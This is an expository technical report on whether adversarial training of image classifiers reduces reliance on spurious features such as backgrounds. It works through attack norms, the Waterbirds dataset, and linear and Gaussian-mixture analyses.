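# Whether adversarially robust image models rely less on spurious correlations

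## What adversarial training and spurious correlations are, and why a link was expected

An image classifier is a computer model, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "panda" or "pelican" to a picture. Adversarial training makes a classifier resist small changes deliberately made to a picture to fool it. A spurious correlation is a pattern that goes with a label in the training pictures but is not part of what the label means, such as the water in most photographs of ducks. Classifiers that depend on such patterns fail where the patterns are missing. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites medical models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on hospital-specific markers and generalised poorly to new hospitals.

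In both cases the classifier seems to be using the wrong evidence, and many researchers expected that a remedy for one weakness would help with the other. Testing this requires exact definitions, because "robust" and "feature" have narrower meanings in this field than in ordinary speech.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a neural network trained on the large labelled photo collection ImageNet, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. With a faint pattern of noise added, the network labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a human viewer sees no difference between the two versions.

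Goodfellow and his co-authors made the noise with what they called the fast gradient sign method. An image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. For each number, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction. That is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Such tiny steps matter because they add up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of *n* input numbers, with weights of average size *m*. If every input moves by ε in the direction that pushes the sum toward a wrong answer, the sum moves by ε × *m* × *n*. For a typical colour photograph, *n* is more than a hundred thousand, so the sum can change a lot even when ε is tiny. Random noise of the same size does not do this, because its changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a set of handwritten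 digits. Their network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits after ordinary training and 86.2% or 90.4% after training on random noise, depending on the kind of noise. After training on attacked digits, the error fell to 17.9%.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

That last remedy is adversarial training: training on inputs that are attacked afresh at each step, so that the model learns to classify them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses. Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss *L* (a number that grows with the model's error) as small as possible on unaltered data. This report's name for the result is a standard model. Mądry and his co-authors let an attacker change each input first:

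$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *D* the distribution the images come from, and δ a change from the set *S* of permitted changes. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ to keep this worst-case loss small.

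In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts from a point near the original image, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moves back to the nearest permitted image if it is outside *S*, and repeats. The training step then updates θ on the attacked image with its original label. Against the strongest attacks the team tried, their best models were more than 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. From here on, "robust model" means a classifier trained this way. Such models are usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered images than normally trained ones.

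A model with a very small worst-case loss resists every change in *S*, but the formula guarantees nothing about changes outside *S*, such as a different background. It also has no term that separates the object from its surroundings. Adversarial training can therefore affect reliance on spurious correlations only indirectly, through the kinds of pattern that a model can still use after the attacker has changed the image.

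### Norms and budgets

Researchers usually define *S* by limiting the size of the change. The limit is called the budget, written ε, and the measure of size is called the attack norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number. The norm and the budget together make up the threat model.

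The choice of norm decides which changes count as small. Suppose the numbers in an image run from 0 to 1, and compare a change of 0.5 to one number with a change of 0.01 to each of 10,000 numbers:

| Change | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 numbers by 0.01 each | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 allows the faint, widespread change but not the single bright dot, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows the dot but not the widespread change. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, all changes share one budget, so an attacker who changes one part of the picture more must change the rest less. Under ℓ∞, each pixel value has its own limit, so changing the sky doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the bird.

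Budgets under different norms are therefore not directly comparable. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) multiplies the ℓ∞ budget by the square root of the number of dimensions to get the matching ℓ2 budget. The lower row of the table follows the same rule, with an ℓ2 size of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

### Core features, spurious features and Waterbirds

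A core feature is a pattern that belongs to the object the label names, such as the shape of a bird's bill. A spurious feature is a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Moayeri and colleagues express this in terms of probability by saying that the label is independent of the spurious features given the core ones. Someone who knows that a bird is a pelican learns nothing more about its species from the lake behind it. But when the bird is hard to see, the lake gives information about the species, so a classifier can benefit from using it.

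The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They started with bird photographs that included an exact outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Because the researchers assigned the backgrounds themselves, the background is known to be the spurious feature.

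Label and background together divide the images into four groups. A group is the set of images that share both a label and a value of the spurious attribute, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) writes it as a pair *g* = (*a*, *y*) of attribute and label. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. Those 56 are about one in twenty of the waterbirds, so there must be roughly 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds. About 180 of the landbirds are on water.

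A classifier that ignored the bird and reported only the background would be right on 95% of these training images. Average accuracy on similar data would make it look very good. It would also be wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. For this reason researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For a model *h*, with *D<sub>g</sub>* standing for the test images in group *g*:

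$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. The background-only classifier would score zero.

Real standard models do better than that, but their worst-group accuracy is still far below their average. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds and measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. The average weights each group by its share of the skewed training set, so the rare groups hardly affect it. The test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, so it includes enough pictures of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them reliably. The same network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it fitted those few pictures without learning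 a rule that carried over to new ones.

The gap persists in recent work. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports 57.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ordinary training. Rebalancing the training data using the true group labels raises it to 85.8%, so the images contain enough information about the birds for a model to do much better.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

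The idea that connects spurious correlations with adversarial examples comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They traced adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label. Earlier accounts had mostly treated these examples as flaws of the model or accidents of high-dimensional data.

Their definitions apply to a task with two labels, which they write as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a function that measures how furry the picture looks. They rescale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than 0, if it correlates with the label:

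$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than 0, if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

Here "inf" is the lowest value an attacker can reach using a change from the permitted set Δ(*x*). A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ of zero or more. It predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

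Two features can be equally useful on clean images but differ in robustness. Suppose one feature is the average blueness of a picture, which varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, a common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10. By shifting every pixel, the attacker can move the average by 0.031, which is about 0.2 standard deviations. If the feature's usefulness was 0.6 on clean images, it is still 0.4 under attack, so the feature is robust. A second feature measures a faint pattern of light and dark pixels. Its usefulness is also 0.6, but its standard deviation is only 0.035, so the same attack moves it by about 0.9 standard deviations. Its usefulness drops to −0.3, which means that on average it now points to the wrong label.

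Standard training does not favor blueness over the faint pattern. Ilyas and colleagues stress that a classifier trained for accuracy will use any available signal, and that for such a classifier a tail or ears are no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern. Under the min-max objective, relying on the faint pattern raises the loss, because the attacker can reverse the pattern at every step. Ilyas and colleagues therefore interpret adversarial training as keeping the classifier from relying on combinations of features that predict the label but stop doing so under attack.

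According to the non-robust-feature account, adversarial examples arise because models use non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that small changes can reverse. Ilyas and his co-authors supported this account with experiments on altered training sets but did not present it as the only cause. They acknowledged that some adversarial examples exploit no such feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of model weights. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their replies to critics, Ilyas and his co-authors added that a useful non-robust feature may exist in the data even if some kinds of model don't learn it.

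### The argument for a link

With these terms in place, the expectation that adversarial training would reduce spurious reliance has two premises:

1. Models are open to attack because they use non-robust features.
2. Spurious features are largely non-robust.

Adversarial training stops a model from using non-robust features. If most spurious features are non-robust, the training should stop the model from using them too, and the model will have to classify by the core features that remain.

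The second premise draws much of its appeal from a comparison with people. A person shown the altered panda still sees a panda, so the noise must have left the panda's defining features intact, and the network must have been reacting to something else. Goodfellow and his co-authors drew a similar conclusion in 2014, writing that such classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". On this view, a robust model, whose answers stay the same where a person's would, should use more of the evidence that a person uses.

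Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) turned the comparison into a causal theory in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*. They treat an image as the effect of its label and of nuisance factors, which can vary without changing the label, such as the background, the viewing angle or a sticker on the object. They argue that ordinary networks overfit to nuisance factors and that attackers exploit this overfitting, which makes attacks and changed backgrounds two cases of the same problem.

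They argued that training on one kind of altered image protects a network against that kind but leaves it fragile to others, so they did not see adversarial training as a solution. In their experiments with MNIST digits, training on horizontal or vertical shifts made accuracy worse on shifts in the other direction. They instead proposed a model that learns how the label, the manipulation and the other causes jointly produce an image, and that can adjust to an unfamiliar manipulation at test time.

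Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, went further and attributed adversarial vulnerability to "the excessive focus of DNNs [deep neural networks] on spurious correlations". In their causal graph, content and style both produce the image, but only content determines the label. Content and style start out independent but become correlated once the image is fixed, because both helped produce it. For example, if a grey blur in a photograph is not a grey bird (content), it is more likely to be fog (style). A network can therefore learn a statistical association between style and label. On their account, the attacker adds an imperceptible change to the image. This change does not repaint the picture's style, but under it the association between style and label is very different from the one the network learned.

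Their training method, also called CausalAdv, is designed to keep that association the same on clean and attacked images. Its objective contains terms for the label and terms for style. When the style terms and the extra clean-image term both have zero weight, the objective reduces to Mądry's adversarial training. Adversarial training is therefore a special case of a method against spurious correlations, which is close to the full argument for a link, although this special case leaves out the style terms.

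The reported experiments tested CausalAdv only against attacks, and none replaced a background or measured accuracy on a minority group. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) with ordinary adversarial training classified 51.9% of images correctly under a 20-step attack. Adding the style terms raised this to 54.4% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.6% to 80.4%. The other datasets were MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

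This causal work argues for only part of what the second premise requires. *CausalAdv* argues that the patterns an attacker exploits are spurious, but the expectation about backgrounds also needs the converse, that spurious patterns are mostly ones an attacker can exploit. Ilyas and his co-authors asserted neither claim. They supplied the first premise and the reason adversarial training acts on non-robust features, but they treated those features as real and informative properties of the data, unfamiliar to people but not errors.

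Other researchers have also linked the two problems. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) offers another causal explanation of adversarial vulnerability and a training penalty meant to make a network learn the causal path from image to label. The survey *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) presents selecting causal features as a way to help models handle both manipulated inputs and unfamiliar settings. In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues wrote that the prevailing argument in the few works that considered both problems was that adversarial vulnerability comes from a focus on spurious correlations. They disputed this argument after noise tests had suggested that robust models can use backgrounds more. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still described adversarial training as a proposed way to make models favour robust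 features, but they also noted the evidence that it can increase reliance on spurious ones.

### Two separate distinctions

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on what the label means. Whether it is robust or non-robust depends on how far a permitted change can move it, and the answer can differ between one norm or budget and another. Neither definition mentions the other, so a feature can fall into any of four classes. Birds and backgrounds like those in Waterbirds supply an illustration of each:

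| | Robust: a small change cannot reverse it | Non-robust: a small change can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Core: belongs to the bird** | The outline of a pelican with its long bill | A fine, low-contrast texture in the plumage |
| **Spurious: only goes with the label in training** | A wide expanse of water behind the bird | A faint grain common to the ocean photographs |

Adversarial training acts on the columns of this table, but researchers hoped it would affect the rows. It penalises reliance on the faint grain, as the argument predicts. For the same reason, it penalises reliance on the plumage texture, even though that texture is sound evidence about the bird. The expanse of water is the awkward case because blue water and green forest differ strongly in colour over a large part of the picture, and an attacker who can change each number by at most 0.031 cannot turn one into the other.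 In the worked example, average blueness kept most of its usefulness under attack, and in Waterbirds blueness indicates the background.

The entries in the table are functions of the pixels, so one object can appear in both columns. For example, a lake has a broad colour, which is hard to erase, and fine ripples, which may be easy to disturb, and a classifier might recognise the lake by either. The second premise is therefore partly a claim about how models detect backgrounds, and looking at the pictures is not enough to settle it.

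In practice, robust features do not always match the human meaning of a label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered their class according to human labellers, but robust models kept their original answers. Some of those models had been mathematically proven not to change their answers. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this excessive stability to "overly-robust predictive features" in standard datasets, which are patterns that predict the label well in the data but stay the same even when the true label changes.

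Authors may also have used "spurious" to mean different things. Moayeri and colleagues note that the spurious features they associate with greater robustness, mainly backgrounds, may differ from the imperceptible features that earlier authors blamed for adversarial vulnerability.

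## Theory: when robust training shifts weight onto a spurious feature

The argument that robust models rely less on spurious correlations assumes that adversarial training drops a spurious feature because an attacker can reverse it. Moayeri and colleagues analysed a linear model exactly and found that adversarial training can put weight on a spurious feature that a standard model ignores, even when the attacker can move that feature as easily as a core one. Whether this happens depends on the attack norm and on the feature's scale, meaning how much it varies relative to the attacker's budget.

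### The linear model

The task is regression, so the label *Y* is a number and not a class. The input *X* is a list of features that follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0. Its covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how strongly the features vary together. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise:

$$Y=\langle X,\theta_0\rangle+W,\qquad W\sim N(0,\sigma_w^2)$$

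The true weights θ₀ are zero for every spurious feature. A spurious feature can still correlate with the label, but only through its correlation with the core features.

A model is another list of weights, θ, and it predicts ⟨*X*, θ⟩. Standard training looks for the weights with the smallest average squared error. With unlimited data and no exactly redundant features, it finds θ₀, so the standard model in this theory puts no weight at all on spurious features. Adversarial training instead minimises the error after the worst permitted change δ:

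$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2\right]$$

This is the min-max objective of Mądry and his co-authors for a linear model with squared error.

### How the attack becomes a penalty on the weights

For a linear model, the inner maximum has an exact formula. The error on one example is *Y* − ⟨*X*, θ⟩ before the attack, and the attacker's change δ subtracts ⟨δ, θ⟩ from it. The attacker therefore makes ⟨δ, θ⟩ as large as possible in magnitude, with the opposite sign to the original error.

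The largest size that ⟨δ, θ⟩ can reach when δ has size at most 1 is called the dual norm of θ. For an attack norm ℓp, the dual norm is ℓq, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1. An attacker with budget ε can therefore add ε‖θ‖<sub>q</sub> to the error. The three attack norms lead to different attacks and different penalties:

| Attack norm | The attacker's best change | Amount added to the error |
|---|---|---|
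| ℓ1 | Spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight | ε × the largest absolute weight |
| ℓ2 | Move each feature in proportion to its weight | ε × the Euclidean length of the weights |
| ℓ∞ | Move every feature by ε | ε × the sum of the absolute weights |

The proof needs two standard inequalities. The triangle inequality shows that the attacked error is at most |*Y* − ⟨*X*, θ⟩| + |⟨δ, θ⟩|, and Hölder's inequality shows that |⟨δ, θ⟩| is at most ε‖θ‖<sub>q</sub>. The attacker can reach this limit, because some δ makes Hölder's inequality exact and either δ or −δ has the right sign. Hence:

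$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

The remaining step is to average over the data. The unattacked error is a sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, with mean 0 and variance

$$\sigma^2=(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta_0)+\sigma_w^2$$

The average absolute value of such a variable is *c*₁σ, where *c*₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. Multiplying out the square and averaging each term gives σ² + 2*c*₁εσ‖θ‖<sub>q</sub> + ε²‖θ‖<sub>q</sub>². With *c*₂ = 1 − *c*₁² ≈ 0.363, this is the same as

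$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma^2+\big(c_1\sigma+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Moayeri and colleagues also proved that this loss is convex in θ, so any local minimum is a global one. The loss depends on the weights only through σ, the typical error on clean data, and the dual norm, which determines how much damage an attacker can do. Reducing the dual norm can mean slightly increasing σ, and using a spurious feature sometimes allows the same reduction with a smaller increase in σ.

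The theorem extends an earlier result for ℓ2 attacks by Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. They studied uncorrelated features and found that the most robust weights are the true weights, all multiplied by the same factor below 1, so a weight of zero stays at zero. The shift onto spurious features therefore occurs only if they are correlated with the core features.

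### An example with two features

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The true weights are (1, 0), the label noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker's budget is 1, which is one standard deviation of either feature.

The true weights have a tiny clean error, but the attacker can add 1 to it, which raises the loss to 1.17. Weights of (0, 0), which predict zero for every input, have a lower loss of 1.01. Among models that use only the core feature, the best weight is about 0.47. Its loss is 0.92 under all three norms, because the norms are equal when only one weight is nonzero.

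Now split the weight evenly, as (0.4, 0.4). The variance of the clean error is

$$\sigma^2=0.6^2+0.4^2-2(0.8)(0.6)(0.4)+0.1^2=0.146$$

which is about half the 0.291 of the core-only model. The spurious feature replaces much of the signal lost by shrinking the core weight. The damage depends on the norm. The largest weight is 0.4, the Euclidean length is 0.57 and the sum is 0.8, which give the losses in the third column below. The last two columns show the weights that minimise the loss formula.

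| Attack | Loss of the best core-only weights | Loss of the even split | Best weights (core, spurious) | Loss of the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | (0.39, 0.39) | 0.55 |
| ℓ2 | 0.92 | 0.81 | (0.44, 0.25) | 0.74 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.92 | 1.27 | (0.47, 0) | 0.92 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature three times larger | 0.92 | 0.76 | (0, 0.20) | 0.65 |

Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 constraint, the attacker has one perturbation budget for both features. If the model uses only the core feature, the attacker uses the whole budget on it. If the model uses both, an ℓ1 attacker can perturb only one of them by the full amount, and an ℓ2 attacker has to split the budget between them. The spurious feature predicts the label less reliably, but using it alongside the core feature makes each unit of the attacker's budget less effective.

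Under ℓ∞, each feature has its own limit, so the attacker can push both by the full amount. Each unit of weight adds the same amount to the attack's effect whichever feature it is on, so splitting the weight doesn't weaken the attack. The weight is best placed on the core feature, which predicts the label better.

Making the spurious feature three times as large changes this calculation. A third of the weight on it now gives the same predictions, so the even split becomes (0.4, 0.13). The sum of the weights falls from 0.8 to 0.53, and the loss falls from 1.27 to 0.76. The loss is lowest, however, when the model drops the core feature and uses only the spurious one. The attacker can still move the spurious feature by 1, but that is now only a third of its standard deviation. In this example, the robust model starts to use the spurious feature once that feature's scale exceeds 1/0.8 = 1.25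 times that of the core feature. A weaker correlation would raise this threshold.

The formula also shows why a spurious feature can help against attacks. When the attack budget is large enough, every weight in the best model is zero. With the core feature alone, this happens at a budget of about 1.25. With both features at equal scale, it happens at about 1.60 under ℓ2 and 2.24 under ℓ1. For budgets between 1.25 and the higher threshold for each norm, only a model that uses the spurious feature can predict better than a constant.

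The extra robustness lasts only while the two features stay correlated. If they become unrelated at test time, the even split's clean squared error rises from 0.15 to 0.53, while the core-only model's error stays at 0.29.

### The five-feature simulation

Moayeri and colleagues minimised their loss numerically for a model with two core features and three spurious ones. All five features have variance 1 and are mixtures of independent Gaussian variables. The core features share two of these variables. Each spurious feature has its own variable and also includes the two core variables, with an adjustable strength η. A spurious feature's correlation with each core feature is about 0.32 when η = 0.25 and about 0.55 when η = 0.5. The noise level is 0.1, as in the example above.

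Their measure of spurious reliance is the norm fraction over spurious features, or NFS. They square every weight and compute what share of the total falls on the spurious features. With θ<sub>S</sub> standing for the weights on those features, this is

$$\mathrm{NFS}(\theta)=\left(\frac{\|\theta_S\|_2}{\|\theta\|_2}\right)^2$$

A model that uses only core features scores 0. In the two-feature example, the best weights score 50% under ℓ1 and 24% under ℓ2.

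In the simulation, NFS rose with the attacker's budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. Under ℓ1 it levelled off at the spurious features' share of all features, which would be 60% if three of five were spurious. Larger feature sets, with 4 or 10 core features, showed the same plateau. The ℓ1 penalty depends only on the largest weight, so making the other weights just as large doesn't increase the penalty, and a large budget pushes all the weights toward the same size, whatever the feature. Many weakly informative background cues could therefore carry more total weight than a few good object cues.

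The researchers then multiplied the spurious features by a scaling factor and repeated the ℓ∞ attack. NFS rose with both the factor and the budget. According to the loss formula, the threshold is about 2.85 times the original scale when η = 0.25, which is higher than in the two-feature example because the correlation is weaker.

The team also tested the effect of breaking the correlation. For each norm, they trained one adversarially robust model on only the core features and another on all five features. They then added random noise to the numbers that determine how each spurious feature mixes the underlying variables. They used η = 0.25 throughout and, for ℓ∞, made the spurious features three times larger, just above the threshold.

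Before the change, either model could have the lower error, depending on the settings. After it, the model with access to all the features consistently lost more accuracy. This result was almost guaranteed, because the change affected only spurious features, which the core-only model does not use. The simulation confirms that the weights adversarial training puts on spurious features are large enough to hurt accuracy, but it does not show how large they would be in an image classifier.

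### Limits of the linear theory

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, whereas in photographs they can overlap. Colour, for instance, can be a spurious feature of the same pixels that show the object's shape. They argue that separate features still cover many important cases, such as backgrounds and extra objects in the scene.

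The theory also describes the average loss over unlimited data, not the result of training on a finite set, but its formula for the inner maximum carries over. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) states the formula as a sum over training examples, with no Gaussian assumption, and uses it to compare adversarial training with two classical methods that keep weights small. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them exactly to zero. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights and usually shrinks them without removing any.

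On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, ℓ∞ adversarial training gave almost the same weights as the lasso over a range of attack budgets. Training with ℓ2 attacks resembled ridge regression until the budget became so large that all the weights went to zero. This agrees with the two-feature example, since ridge regression tends to share weight between correlated features, while the lasso tends to put it on the one that is most useful for its size.

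With limited data, however, standard training may not recover the true weights, so the standard model may already use spurious features before any attack. This is especially likely when there are more weights than training examples, because many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training with a small enough budget yields the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. Under ℓ2, that fit usually puts some weight on spurious features. Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly, as the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and her co-authors did, so the comparison with a standard model that ignores spurious features may not apply to them.

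Javanmard and colleagues also found that, in their linear model, adversarial training reduced the error on clean inputs when there were fewer examples than weights, but increased it when data were plentiful. Their features were uncorrelated, so the result does not show what happens to spurious features.

In the theory of Moayeri and colleagues, the standard model puts no weight on the spurious feature, so adversarial training can only raise that weight or leave it at zero. After some of their image experiments suggested that ℓ∞ training had lowered reliance on backgrounds, the team acknowledged that the theory cannot account for a reduction.

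### A model in which reliance can fall

Wang and colleagues studied the question in January 2026 using a model in which the standard classifier already uses the spurious feature. The label and two attributes each take the value +1 or −1. The core attribute always equals the label, and the spurious attribute equals it with probability ζ. In the Waterbirds training set, where the spurious attribute is the background, ζ would be 0.95. At test time ζ is 0.5, so the spurious attribute gives no information about the label.

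The classifier does not observe the attributes directly. It receives a noisy measurement of each, called *z*₁ for the core attribute and *z*₂ for the spurious one. Each measurement comes from one of two Gaussian clusters, centred at +μ and −μ, depending on the attribute. This arrangement is called a Gaussian mixture. How far apart the two clusters are, compared with their spread, is the feature's separability:

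$$m_n=\mu_n^{\top}\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n$$

For a single number with variance 1, this is μ². When the core clusters overlap, the core measurement doesn't fully determine the label, so the spurious measurement helps predict it. In the regression model, spurious features add nothing once the core features are known. The mixture is therefore closer than the regression model to a photograph in which the bird is partly hidden.

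Two of the three authors had already worked out how a standard classifier behaves on such data. Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, showed that the most accurate linear classifier has weights Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ on the core feature and τΣ₂⁻¹μ₂ on the spurious one. The number τ satisfies

$$\tau=\tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}-\frac{\tau\,m_1m_2}{m_1+\tau^2m_2}\right)$$

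With ζ = 0.5, τ is zero and the classifier ignores the spurious feature. As ζ rises, τ generally rises too. In a simulation with ζ = 0.999 and a separability of 5 for both features, accuracy on balanced test data was 82.7%. Making the spurious feature less separable raised accuracy, and making the core feature less separable lowered it. Wang and Wang also varied the correlation in Waterbirds and found that the accuracy of real networks closely followed the curve their theory predicted. This is some evidence that the mixture describes images reasonably well, at least for models trained without attacks.

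### Attacks on the mixture model

Adversarial training is hard to analyse in this model because the attack changes whenever the classifier does. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a two-stage stand-in:

1. Fit a classifier to the clean data and use it to compute an attack on every training example.
2. Fit a new classifier to the attacked examples, then test it on clean, balanced data.

An ℓ∞ attack moves each feature by the same amount toward the wrong label, while an ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to the weight the first classifier gave it.

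A small example shows why the norms have different effects. Let both features be single numbers with variance 1 and clusters at +1 and −1, and let ζ = 0.7. The core feature has an average signal of 1 toward the correct label. The spurious feature's average signal is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, because it points toward the wrong label 30% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 reduces each signal by 0.1, which is 10% of the core signal but 25% of the spurious signal, so the spurious feature becomes relatively less useful for classification.

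The matching ℓ2 budget is 0.14, after scaling up by √2 for the two dimensions. The clean classifier gives the spurious feature about a fifth of the weight it gives the core feature, so the attacker mostly perturbs the core feature. The attack removes about 14% of the core signal and 7% of the spurious signal, which makes the spurious feature more useful relative to the core feature.

The results below come from carrying out both stages for this case and two others, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Each entry is the weight on the spurious feature divided by the weight on the core feature.

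| Data | Clean training | After ℓ∞ attack | After ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.7, equal separability (clusters at ±1 for both) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| ζ = 0.95, core feature easier to separate (±1.5 against ±1) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| ζ = 0.95, spurious feature easier to separate (±1 against ±1.5) | 0.93 | 1.06 | 1.07 |

The ℓ∞ attack reduces spurious reliance in the first two cases and increases it in the third. The ℓ2 attack increases it in all three. The effects on accuracy are modest. In the first case, the ℓ∞ attack raises accuracy on balanced data from 83.1% to 83.4%. In the third, it lowers accuracy from 67.3% to 65.2%.

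Wang and colleagues found the same pattern over a much wider range of settings, with cluster centres between 0.5 and 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.01. When the spurious correlation was moderate, training with ℓ∞ attacks improved accuracy on balanced data for many combinations of separability. When the correlation was very strong, it helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. Wang and colleagues connect this condition with simplicity bias, the tendency of a model to learn the easiest pattern. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate, training with either ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks reduced accuracy on balanced data. The ℓ2 simulations showed a few isolated improvements, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise because neighbouring settings did not show them.

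The two-stage stand-in differs from real adversarial training because its attacker never responds to the second classifier. In the regression theory, spreading the weight helps because the attacker responds to every possible set of weights. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained linear classifiers on attacks recomputed at every step, and the results matched the two-stage version. Both tests used artificial data with two features and a very small attack budget. Wang and colleagues ran no experiments on images, because separability is hard to measure or adjust there, and they did not work out the full theory of repeated attacks.

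### What the theories predict for images

Both theories predict that ℓ2 adversarial training will increase reliance on a spurious background. In the regression model, this reliance grows with the perturbation budget until the weights approach zero. Relying on the background may help while it matches the label, but should hurt when it no longer does.

The background's size is another reason to expect this under ℓ2. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 3 evenly over a region of 10,000 pixel values can change the region's average brightness by 3/√10,000 = 0.03. Over 40,000 values, the change is only 0.015. So if the background covers four times as much of the image as the bird, the attacker can change the background's average only half as much as the bird's. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 4/255 can change either average by about 0.016, so area makes no difference.

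For ℓ∞ training, reliance on backgrounds should rise when they differ strongly in colour or brightness and almost always match the label, as the water and forest in Waterbirds do. If the match is looser, or if the object is easier to recognise than its surroundings, reliance could stay the same or fall. Moayeri and colleagues express the first condition, a strong difference between backgrounds, as the scale of a feature, while Wang and colleagues express it as the feature's separability. In the mixture with a fixed spread, moving the clusters apart increases both.

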